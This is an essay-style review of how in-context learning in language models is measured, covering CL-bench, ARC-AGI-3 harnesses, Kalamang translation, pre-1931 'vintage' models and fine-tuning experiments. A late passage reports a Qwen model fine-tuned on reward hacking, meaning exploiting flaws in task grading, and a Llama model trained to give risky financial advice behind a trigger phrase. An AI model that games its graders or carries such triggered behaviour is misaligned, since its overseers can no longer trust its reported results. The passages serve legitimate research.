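One objection to *CL-bench* is that it fails an otherwise correct answer for a single slip. *ContextGuard* (2026) points out that a model can follow the main line of reasoning and still miss a few scattered requirements. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to calculate the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field. It got the angle right but failed because it didn't justify its assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the position data.

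Small error rates compound across many requirements, as they do across a long chain of steps. A model that satisfied each of 17 requirements 95% of the time, independently, would satisfy all of them only 42% of the time. Format errors occurred in 35.3% of GPT-5.1's failures. Counting all those failures as successes would raise its score from 23.7% to about 51%, but fixing the format errors alone would raise it less, because many of those answers had other faults. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant context in 55.3% of its failures and misused the context in 61.5%.

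*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026) provides a more direct measure. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort satisfied 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks, because a task counted as solved only if every requirement was met. Most failed answers missed more than one requirement, although the paper describes most of them as near misses. Only 281, or 19%, missed exactly one. Counting those as solved would raise the score to about 37%, so the strict scoring lowers it considerably. On average, the failed answers satisfied about 64% of their requirements.

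It isn't obvious that format errors should be forgiven. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a manual that requires the log to contain an exact warning phrase if a reserved event number is missing. A model that notices the gap but leaves out the phrase has made a format error, and has also failed to follow a conditional rule that it could only have learned from the prompt, which is what we want to measure. A missing unit in a physics answer is much weaker evidence of whether a model can learn new rules.

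The marking is another source of error. GPT-5.1 judged all the answers, including its own, and agreed with two other models more than 90% of the time. People who checked 100 of its judgements found over 90% of them correct. If the remaining errors all went in one direction, they could shift a score by several points, about the size of the gap between many of the models. Dou and colleagues did not test people on the tasks, so we can't tell from the 23.7% figure whether models do worse than a careful human newcomer.

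### Why twelve methods helped little

To test whether models fail because they can't find the relevant passages in a long document, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 twelve kinds of assistance. Some retrieved relevant passages or reorganised the context, and others had the model criticise its own answers or check them against a list it wrote. The best method raised the model's score by less than one point, to 23.3%, and the worst lowered it to 19%.

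The published percentages for the twelve methods are consistent with a sample of 300 tasks. With so few tasks, chance can easily move a score by a few points, so these results are stronger evidence against a large improvement than against a small one.

Their explanation is that finding facts wasn't the main difficulty. They sorted the requirements into content and local specifications, such as an answer's format, the order of steps or the handling of exceptions. Specifications made up 55.4% of the requirements and content 22.6%, and the rest were ambiguous. Nothing in the user's question indicated 76.7% of the specifications, although nearly all of them were somewhere in the prompt. A search for passages related to the question would tend to miss these. For example, if someone asks which invoices are overdue, a search for "overdue" won't find a note on page 40 that all lists must be sorted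 by supplier number.

They then had the model list everything the context required before it answered. A second step checked the draft answer against this list, and a third made corrections. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1%, Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. Lists from other tasks brought the score below its starting point, and generic criticism with the same amount of computation gave no improvement. The content of the list therefore mattered, though the model had also seen examples of good lists from other tasks.

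The lists covered 94.4% of the official specifications, but GPT-5.1 still failed 72% of the tasks. A model that can report a new rule may still not follow it in a longer answer, as with GPT-4 and base 9.

### Later scores and follow-ups

The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.4 ranked first on *CL-bench* with 27.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was eighth of 36 entries, with 20.8%. These models are older than the ones that did well on ARC-AGI-3 in the summer and autumn, so their scores are a poor guide to the current limit. The contexts are also public now, so a model trained on them could do well without learning anything from its prompt. The test with the contexts removed would therefore have to be repeated for each new model.

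Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes *CL-bench* as a test of learning that excludes the recall of memorised facts. That description was reasonable in February, but it may stop being true as the test material spreads. Dou and colleagues also suggest training models on synthetic tasks of the same kind. This would give models practice at reading unfamiliar rulebooks, but each new rulebook could still contain rules that were absent from training. Better scores after such training would be evidence of improved in-context learning if the tests used new rulebooks.

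*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to images, such as maps, charts and pages from financial reports. It separately tests finding evidence in the context, applying new facts with familiar methods, and learning new rules or conclusions. The best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1 overall. InternVL3.5 did best at finding evidence and learning new rules, while Qwen3.5-Plus did best at applying new facts. Each ability had different test questions, so differences in scores between abilities could partly reflect the choice of questions.

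Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes another follow-up, whose 405 tasks use everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's behaviour. People rarely learn local rules from a tidy manual, so these tasks are closer to how a model might have to learn the habits of an office. Their contexts are less clearly absent from the training data, though, because ordinary messages have a lot in common.

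### Kalamang from one grammar book

Language models can also be tested on real languages with very few speakers. Kalamang, spoken in western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a collection of sentences with translations, then asked them to translate new sentences.

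The translations were scored with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best results were 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google later reported in *Gemini 1.5* (2024) that its model, given the materials in one long prompt, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from them.

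In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the book's explanations and example sentences separately. Nearly all of the improvement came from the example sentences, so they questioned whether the model had learned the language from the explanations of its rules. They found similar results for Nepali and Guarani. They also fine-tuned an ordinary translation model, and it performed about as well as a large language model with the book in its prompt.

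One plausible reason is that a sentence and its translation convey both vocabulary and grammar. An explanation can state that a language puts the verb last, but the reader still needs to know the verb. The chrF metric also favours vocabulary over grammar, because it gives credit for correct words even when they are in the wrong order.

Explanations may be more useful for tasks other than translation. Aycock and colleagues also tested models on judging whether sentences were grammatical and on labelling the parts of words. A short summary of the language's grammatical features gave the best results on these tasks. They concluded that the material should suit the task, with translated examples for translation and grammatical information for grammatical tasks.

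The result weakens the claim that models learned to translate Kalamang from stated rules, but learning from the example sentences in the prompt is still in-context learning. A model could have produced much of its translation by looking up words and copying phrases from similar sentences, as Wang's small transformers did with unfamiliar labels. Since the grammar book is available online, researchers who repeat the test with a newer model should first check how well it translates without the book in its prompt.

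### ARC-AGI-3

In *CL-bench* and the Kalamang tests, the model has all the evidence before it starts. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experimenting what the actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. According to the April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the highest-scoring model at release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%.

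By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. It sends the model what a player would see, carries out the model's moves and controls what stays in the prompt. The foundation's Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models. The Provider Adapter harness used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

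The difference of 37.2 points shows how much the result depends on the setup around the model, not progress over time, since both scores date from the same day. Anything the model learns during a game has to remain in its context. If it learns on move 40 that red squares send the player back to the start, and that record is gone by move 400, it has to learn the rule again or it may keep losing.

A failure in the Standard harness is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't infer a rule. The model may have inferred the rule and then lost it, or lost an observation it needed. This also makes the 0.50% score from March harder to interpret, since a better way of keeping evidence might have raised it. We can't estimate the increase from Astra's results, because a weaker model might not have made useful discoveries to keep.

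The 99.9% is the score for the model and harness together. The Next Web (2026) attributed it in a headline to "a harness, not the model", but a harness that only manages context doesn't work out the rules of a game. Under the definition used here, Astra's success still counts as in-context learning if the added features preserved or condensed what it had found out, but it wouldn't be a fair test of discovery if they supplied hints about the games. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare developers.

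The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% can't be attributed to in-context learning alone either. Astra and Opus 4.6 have different weights, and developers had six months after the release to train models on similar games. Not all the scored games are public, but a public set of 25 shows what they are like. The findings on soft contamination suggest that practice with such games could help on unseen ones. Exploring a strange game might then have been a familiar task for Astra, even though the particular rules were new. Learning new rules within a familiar task would still be a useful ability, but it would be weaker evidence of what models can do in a setting unlike any they have practised in.

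### Stated, shown and discovered rules

The scores aren't directly comparable. Astra's 99.9% for discovering rules is far above any score on *CL-bench*, where the rules are mostly stated. But a *CL-bench* answer can fail because of one missing unit, and the games don't require a written report. The models also differ in age, and the tests differ in how much reading they require.

Comparisons within one study hold more factors constant. In the Kalamang experiments, the language and the scoring stayed the same, and examples helped far more than explanations. In *CL-bench*, by contrast, average scores were higher for stated rules than for laws that had to be inferred from data, although length and task type may explain part of that difference. Together, these results give no general reason to expect stating a rule to work better or worse than showing it.

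Claude Opus 5's ARC-AGI scores allow a rough comparison between rules a model is shown through examples and rules it has to discover. In the older ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, and has to make the same change to a new grid. ARC Prize reports that at high reasoning effort, Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2, but 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, where it has to find the evidence itself. For this model, finding and keeping track of the evidence may have been harder than seeing the pattern in examples chosen by somebody else. Practice on the older kind of puzzle could also explain some of the gap, because such puzzles have been public for years.

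Discovery also has an advantage, because a player who has misunderstood a rule can see that a move didn't work and try something else. A model that misreads a rule in a manual gets no such feedback and may repeat the mistake in every answer. The checking step in Zhong's method partly substitutes for this feedback, but it relies on the model to detect its own mistakes.

A fairer comparison would use the same invented rule each time. For the Thursday rule, one prompt could state it in a manual, another could list past invoices, and a third could let the model submit trial invoices to the payment system. All three versions would end with the same new invoices, scored only on whether each got the right number of signatures. Researchers could also limit how many invoices the model sees in the list and how many it can submit, so that it has the same amount of evidence in both cases.

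## Models trained only on text from before a known date

Researchers can make sure that a model hasn't read certain material by inventing the material or by training a new model only on text that predates it. The programming language Python first appeared in 1991, so a model whose training text ends in 1930 can't have read any Python unless later text got in by mistake. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call such systems "vintage" language models and credit the phrase to Owain Evans.

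A 1930 training cutoff excludes copies of Python programs and the paraphrases and similar exercises that a search of web text can miss. It also excludes the textbooks and forum posts that explain the language.

The new material can still use old ideas. People wrote about functions, remainders and inverse operations long before 1931, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace published a step-by-step procedure for a computing machine that Charles Babbage had designed. A Python program is therefore an unknown notation to a vintage model, but the operations it describes are partly familiar.

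Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is no substitute for training a model only on text from before then. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that such role-play doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge connected to the question only through cause and effect.

### Less text and more errors

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. Other projects had much less text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens and trained TypewriterLM on about 2.6 passes through them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models with at most 349 million parameters, trained on 6.7 billion tokens of Polish from up to 1918.

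All this text started out on paper, and the software that transcribes scanned pages makes many mistakes, such as "Emerald Cit4" for "Emerald City" in one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on conventional machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which defeats the purpose of the date limit.

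A vintage model may therefore fail at a new task because it is small or learned from damaged text, rather than because the task is new, so its successes are easier to interpret than its failures.

### Writing Python after seeing a few examples

Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could write Python when given several randomly chosen Python functions as examples in the prompt. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that describe in English what a function should do. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

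This scoring method is generous because a model that gets a problem right in 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100. The score measures whether at least one attempt is correct, so a model can do well even when nearly all its programs are wrong.

For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained modern twins, models with the same architecture, on web text that included code. The vintage models scored far lower than these twins, although the vintage models' scores rose slowly with more training computation. Every correct program from a vintage model was either a simple one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small modification of an example in the prompt.

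The gap between the twins may not come only from never having seen code, because the old text also has more transcription errors and covers different subjects. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests of knowledge, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 only halved the difference. The two models were closer on basic language understanding and numeracy. Yakura and colleagues point out that every available comparison model differs from a vintage one in more than its cutoff.

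If the training data contained no text from after the cutoff date, even the simplest correct programs are evidence of some in-context learning. To add two inputs, a model has to write "return" followed by an expression, and it could only have learned that convention from the prompt. These programs are only weak evidence that a model can learn a programming language this way, because they test much less of the language than a program that needs a loop or several dependent steps.

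### One changed sign

The most interesting success involved a cipher. The problem supplies a function called encode_shift, which moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and asks for decode_shift, which should undo this. If we number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25, the encoding function replaces a letter's number $n$ with

$$(n + 5) \bmod 26$$

The letters of "day" have the numbers 3, 0 and 24. Adding 5 gives 8, 5 and 29, and taking the remainder after division by 26 turns 29 into 3, so "day" becomes "ifd".

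Talkie's answer repeated the body of the encoding function with a single change, a minus in place of the plus before the 5:

$$(n - 5) \bmod 26$$

This turns 8, 5 and 3 into 3, 0 and −2. In Python, the remainder of −2 divided by 26 is 24, so the result is "day" again. In some other languages, such as C, the remainder would be −2, and the same edit would fail for encoded letters from "a" to "e". Talkie had little basis for knowing which convention Python uses, so this part of its success was probably luck.

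Levine and colleagues think the answer suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Old text could have taught talkie that decoding undoes encoding and that subtraction undoes addition. On this reading, talkie correctly applied both ideas to a notation it had encountered only in the prompt.

But a model could also produce the answer by copying the example imperfectly. The line that does the encoding contains three plus or minus signs. Changing the first gives the decoder, while changing either of the others gives wrong letters or an error. A model that usually copied the line exactly but changed one of the three signs at random in 3% of its attempts would be right 1% of the time and have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

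One correct answer can't distinguish these explanations, but the full set of attempts could. If talkie often changed the first sign and rarely changed the other two, random copying errors would be a poor explanation. Another test would be to request a function that applies the shift twice, which should keep the sign and change the 5 to 10. A third could start with an encoding function that subtracts, so the decoder has to add.

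The disagreement is about whether talkie inferred what the new function had to do or only reproduced the old one with a lucky change. Either way, its answer depended on the function in the prompt, so it counts as in-context learning.

### How later text gets in

Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as "contamination-free by construction", but talkie doesn't fully meet this description. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed, including the National Recovery Act of 1933. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier 7-billion-parameter version had clearly learned about Roosevelt's presidency and that the 13-billion-parameter model has also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

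Temporal leakage is the presence of information from after the cutoff date in a model's training data. It can happen when a library catalogue gives a modern book the wrong date, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues tried to remove such documents with a classifier that looked for anachronistic sequences of words, but it missed some.

Leaked text matters for the Python test only if it includes program code. A misdated history book could explain talkie's knowledge of the United Nations without containing any code. The kinds of document most likely to leak, such as reprints and annotated editions, rarely contain Python. But even a tiny leak of Python would be large compared with the prompt. If one token in a million came from Python programs, talkie would have been trained on 260,000 tokens of Python.

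Leakage would make the vintage models look better than they should, so it can't explain why they did so badly, but it does weaken the few successes as evidence. The successful programs were only one-line programs and small edits, which is some reassurance, because a model that had read much Python should have managed more. Searching the training text for typical Python phrases would give better evidence. It would also be more reliable than searching for a legal rule, because Python requires certain words and symbols and can't be paraphrased freely.

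Fine-tuning can also introduce modern patterns into a model trained only on old text. To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably affects talkie's behaviour. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the style of internet lists. The base model, which has had no fine-tuning, is therefore better for testing whether a model can learn something absent from its training.

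### Filtering by vocabulary

Luo and colleagues tried to keep traces of modern text out of TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a training cutoff of 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses, publishers' details and similar additions from the scanned text. They also built the model's token vocabulary from the old text, so that it wouldn't contain tokens chosen to suit modern writing.

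Their main contribution concerns the examples for fine-tuning. Each example has an instruction and a response, and every response comes from a passage written before 1914. A program checks each word $w$ in a response and rejects the whole response unless

$$w \in V(p) \cup A$$

where $V(p)$ is the set of words in the source passage $p$, and $A$ is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". The check allows for small changes in word endings and for corrected scanning errors. Any number in the response must also occur in the passage.

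If the passage is "The clerk signs each invoice on Thursday," the response "The clerk signs on Thursday" would pass, but "The clerk emails each invoice" would not, because "emails" isn't in the passage. The rule is much stricter than asking a modern model to write in an old style, but it checks words rather than ideas. The sentence "Time runs slower near heavy bodies" states a consequence of general relativity in words that were all common in 1913. It would pass if the passage contained them all, though few passages would.

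The process still used modern models. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples, and people then checked these examples for modern knowledge. TypewriterLM learned from them to write instructions for other old passages, and a language model helped select 287,860 of the resulting pairs.

Luo and colleagues tested the cutoff with descriptions of 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025. For each description, they calculated how improbable the model found it, in bits per byte:

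$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{-\ln P}{B \ln 2}$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the description, and $B$ is the description's length in bytes. A 100-byte description with a probability of $2^{-150}$ has a score of 1.5. The vintage models' scores rose for events after the cutoff, while those of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed comparatively flat.

This is good evidence that most later knowledge is absent, but small leaks may not show up in an average. For example, Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, even though talkie knows about the United Nations.

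### Newer models and their scores

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they hoped to release a vintage model at the level of GPT-3 that summer. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Other recent vintage models are smaller, including TypewriterLM, which was available by late May. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes another of these smaller models, which has 340 million parameters and which Cristi Constantin built for about 80 dollars.

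Luo and colleagues compared several base models on multiple-choice tests. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions and are unrelated to the ARC-AGI games. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Guessing gives about 25% accuracy on each.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
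| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

On two of the three tests, Talkie did only a little better than GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model with about an eighth as many parameters. Questions about things unknown in 1930 may have lowered Talkie's scores, but the results still suggest that the best vintage models are only about as capable as web-trained models from 2019. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of what a larger model could learn from its prompt.

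*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, found that the chat version of talkie struggled even to fill in missing parts of a text. It did better at writing passages suited to a historical setting, where it beat other open-weight models and GPT-4o. Recent reasoning models, whose training data had no date limit, scored over 90% on the knowledge and fill-in tasks. Talkie's trouble with simple instructions is another reason to interpret its failures cautiously, since it may not follow a new rule even when the prompt states it clearly.

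### Machina Mirabilis and the relativity test

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis involved a much harder task than the Python task. Hla gave GPT-1900, the pre-1900 model in the table, observations that had led physicists to relativity and quantum theory, to see whether it would arrive at the same ideas.

Answers to such prompts are hard to score, because a judge who knows the theory can read it into a vague sentence. For example, a judge might see quantum theory in a statement that light consists of particles, which Newton had proposed two centuries before the cutoff. It would be much better evidence if the model said that each particle's energy is proportional to the light's frequency. Fine-tuning can also teach the model the theory it was supposed to discover, if a judge that knows the physics rewards answers for sounding right. GPT-1900's base model did no better than guessing on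 the harder school science questions, so we would need strong controls before counting an occasional correct sentence about relativity as a discovery.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test for general relativity. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive the theory as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider success a sign of artificial general intelligence. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that he expects a system to pass within the next decade.

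Talkie is unsuitable for this test because its training text includes more than a decade of writing about general relativity. TypewriterLM's cutoff is early enough, but its training text is in English, while Einstein published in German. Only 0.13% of that text is scientific papers from the Royal Society. A training set that ends in 1913 can therefore lack much of what a physicist could have read by then.

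The contents of the training text also affect what a success would show. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models can find patterns and derive consequences but can't invent a new explanation of the kind Einstein needed. Physicists at the time had few observations that Newton's theory couldn't explain. The main one was a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had proposed a hidden planet to explain it. Zahavy thinks the decisive step was Einstein's idea that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions.

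But Einstein had published the idea about gravity and acceleration by 1907. A complete collection of texts up to 1911 would contain it, along with special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces. A model that passed Hassabis's test could therefore have read about the step that Zahavy considers decisive. It would still have had to combine these ideas into a theory that nobody had written down, which took Einstein until 1915. That would be impressive, but it would be weaker evidence that a model can form a wholly new concept. A cutoff of 1900 would exclude much more of this earlier work.

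In the test Hassabis describes, the model learns the physics during training, so the test also isn't mainly about learning from a prompt. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) outlines a version closer to that, which would remove general relativity from the training text and give the system earlier observations and requirements that a theory has to satisfy. Even then, whoever chooses the observations may give away part of the answer. For example, mentioning only Mercury's orbit and people in falling lifts reveals which of thousands of known facts matter.

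To find out what the prompt contributed, researchers could run the test with the observations, without them, and with altered ones. For example, if the prompt described experiments in which heavy objects fall faster than light ones, a free-falling person would no longer be weightless relative to everything around them, and Einstein's starting point would be wrong. A model that learned from the prompt should then propose a different theory. If it still produced general relativity, it would probably be repeating something from its training, so altering the observations would also help to detect leakage.

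*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* argues that failure under controlled conditions would teach us something about both AI and physics. But failure by a model like GPT-1900 would teach us very little. We would learn more if a model could derive the theory when given Einstein's assumptions but couldn't find those assumptions from the observations, because we'd know it could do the mathematics.

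## Fine-tuning experiments that leave conditions out

Training a model from scratch on old text is expensive and has so far produced weak models. Experimenters can instead fine-tune a capable model on a behaviour under some conditions, leave other conditions out, and then state an omitted condition in the prompt. Because they choose the fine-tuning examples, they know exactly which conditions are missing from them. But pretraining, the model's original training on a large body of text, may have included an omitted condition, so a correct response doesn't prove that the model can handle a condition absent from all its training.

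Suppose every fine-tuning prompt at the tile importer contains the instruction "If the invoice arrived on a Thursday, ask for two signatures, otherwise ask for one", followed by an invoice that arrived on a Monday. The correct response is always to ask for one signature, which a model can learn to do either by checking the day or by ignoring it. Only a prompt with a Thursday invoice would distinguish the two. A capable model could probably follow the instruction before fine-tuning, so the experiment tests whether fine-tuning leaves that ability intact.

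### When a condition never varies in training

Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, mostly on Qwen3-235B. In one, the prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if a number x was below 0.9, and like an academic otherwise. x was below 0.9 in every training prompt. Qwen followed this rule before fine-tuning, and so did GPT-4o mini, which wrote the training responses. After fine-tuning, Qwen wrote like a seven-year-old even when x was above 0.9.

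The same thing happened in almost every experiment where a flag, such as a number or a year, selected one of two stated behaviours, even when the researchers mixed in ordinary examples of following instructions.

Varying the tag in training could prevent the failure. When a tag in the prompt always specified English during fine-tuning, the model later answered in English even if the tag specified Spanish. When the training tags specified English, French or German at random, the model followed the Spanish tag, although no fine-tuning example had contained it. A mixture of English, British English and Scottish English was not varied enough. Similarly, the small regression transformers solved omitted tasks only when the training tasks were spread widely.

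The researchers offer a simple regression as a possible explanation. Suppose a model predicts

$$\hat{y} = a + b f$$

where $f$ is a flag that is 0 in every training example, and training adds a small penalty for large weights. The term $bf$ is then always zero, so $b$ has no effect on the fit and the penalty shrinks it to zero. When the flag changes to 1, the model still predicts $a$. If training contains both values of the flag, $b$ affects the fit and survives.

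This doesn't explain why the model loses its response to the flag sooner than other abilities that the fine-tuning doesn't use. Most of the fine-tuned models kept over 90% of their original score on a general knowledge test. A reader of the work suggested that training on another model's outputs damages instruction-following in general, and that the ignored flags are a symptom. That may be partly right, but it wouldn't easily explain why the model trained on three languages still responded to the tag for a fourth.

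Some of the results are hard to explain. Training on English made the model ignore a Spanish tag, but training on Spanish didn't make it ignore an English one. A model trained on requests to mention elephants still mentioned cats when asked, whereas one trained to mention plants kept mentioning plants when asked for animals. Within the Qwen family, larger models were more likely to lose the conditional behaviour. A preference for simpler behaviours may not fully explain what networks learn, since researchers who trained small networks on examples that fitted two different mathematical operations found no measure of simplicity that always predicted which operation the networks would learn.

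The behaviours a model starts with can also determine the outcome. Other researchers built a model that behaved like a mixture of conditional policies, each with an assigned behaviour for each kind of prompt. They used two sets of prompts that contained the same questions but began with different strings. Reinforcement learning on either set reduced performance on the other to zero.

Suppose that policy A answers well after string 1 and badly after string 2, and policy B does the reverse. Rewarding good answers after string 1 makes A more probable, so bad answers after string 2 also become more probable, even though no training step rewarded them. The researchers set up this combination of policies deliberately and acknowledge that natural failures may look different. Still, the experiment shows that a model can succeed in training and fail completely on the same questions under another condition.

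### Traits that depend on the training prompt

Fine-tuned models can also make the opposite mistake and treat an irrelevant feature of the training prompt as a condition. Much of the evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a method for training on examples that contain both a wanted and an unwanted trait. For example, the training responses might be in French and entirely in capitals, when the developer wants only the French. During training, the prompt asks for capitals. After training, the developer removes that request and hopes the model will still respond in French but without the capitals.

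When researchers tried this with one fixed training prompt, the model almost stopped writing in French too. The prompt had never asked for French, but the model had learned to write it mainly when the request for capitals was present, which the researchers call conditionalisation. When they trained on many rephrasings of the request, so that no single wording occurred every time, the model wrote in French again and still avoided capitals.

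The remedy worked less well in most of the researchers' other experiments, where rephrasing the prompt also brought back some of the unwanted trait. Training with irrelevant prompts sometimes suppressed a trait in tests without those prompts, but in an experiment with Spanish and capitals it made both traits generalise better. Results typically come from one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. There is good evidence that models can tie a trait to an incidental feature, but we can't use it to predict how strongly they will do so in a new case.

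This makes it risky to conclude that a model never learned something because it fails when the prompt changes. If the tile importer fine-tunes a model on prompts that all begin with the firm's address, the model may countersign invoices correctly only when the address is there. Someone who tests it without the address would underestimate what it had learned.

One experiment produced both mistakes with nearly the same training. Researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on examples of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Telling the model to hack during training (inoculation) and not to hack afterwards greatly reduced the hacking. But when they wrote the instruction as a flag, with 0 for hacking and 1 for following the user's intentions, the model hacked at least as much as without inoculation. Rewording the test prompt made the method work again. The model apparently ignored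 the flag when the rest of the prompt resembled the training prompts, and stopped hacking when it didn't.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning did not reliably confine a harmful behaviour to an arbitrary trigger. The experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger phrase as the system message (the instructions placed before a conversation). It then tested the model on questions unrelated to finance, with the trigger and with five other system messages. Adding a term to the training loss reliably confined the harmful behaviour to the trigger, without weakening the behaviour when the trigger was present.

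### Conditions that training describes but never demonstrates

Fine-tuning data may include a statement about a condition but no examples of the behaviour under it. For instance, the importer's files could include a memo about the Thursday rule but no Thursday invoices. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested whether such statements change what a model does.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on 24 demonstrations in which an assistant refused to answer questions about medical problems, such as an infected ear, but gave advice about broken objects, such as a chair. The demonstrations left out four body parts and four objects. For half of these, the training data also contained statements that the assistant should give advice, and for the other half, statements that it should refuse. Each statement appeared in many phrasings. The statements were not in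 the test prompts, so any effect had to come from the weights.

Advice in the demonstrations always began with "Sure" and refusals with "Sorry". Meinke and Evans compared the probabilities of these two words in a model $M$ that had learned from the statements and a model $D$ that had learned only from the demonstrations:

$$s\left(\log \frac{p_M(\text{Sure})}{p_M(\text{Sorry})} - \log \frac{p_D(\text{Sure})}{p_D(\text{Sorry})}\right)$$

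The sign $s$ is +1 if the statements recommended advice and −1 if they recommended refusal, so a positive result means that the model moved toward the recommended response. The average over 20 runs was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. This multiplies the odds of the recommended response by about 1.8, which would raise a 1% probability of giving advice to 1.8%. Meinke and Evans describe it as a rise from 1% to 3%.

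In a second task, models wrote profiles of teachers from different countries. The demonstrations suggested that teachers in a region were mostly men or mostly women, while statements about some countries left out of the demonstrations contradicted the pattern. The statements again had a small effect, and control experiments indicated that keyword matching did not explain it. The effect grew surprisingly little between models with 330 million and 175 billion parameters.

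Later results also show that stated information can influence behaviour beyond the training examples. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on conversations with liberal or conservative views also affected results on a task that measured gender bias. The shift in views was weaker for questions further in meaning from the training conversations. In a related experiment by other researchers, a model answered in German after fine-tuning on two separate facts that together implied it should. It did so only when the training data included at least ten paraphrases of each fact.

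These experiments don't test in-context learning, because the crucial information is in the training data. They do show that it can be hard to tell whether a pattern is absent from that data. A search for examples of people countersigning Thursday invoices would miss the memo, even though the memo could make a model slightly more likely to respond that way.

### Rules that no training example states

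In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give the distances and directions between well-known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but none of the training examples included this fact. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and they added small random errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with memorised figures.

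The ten fine-tuned models named the unknown cities correctly 56% of the time on average. They also answered questions about a city's country and typical food better than the baseline. The fine-tuning examples didn't mention food, so the models had to combine the location they had inferred with knowledge from pretraining. Fine-tuning can therefore lead to a behaviour that its examples never show, if the model learned the connecting facts in pretraining.

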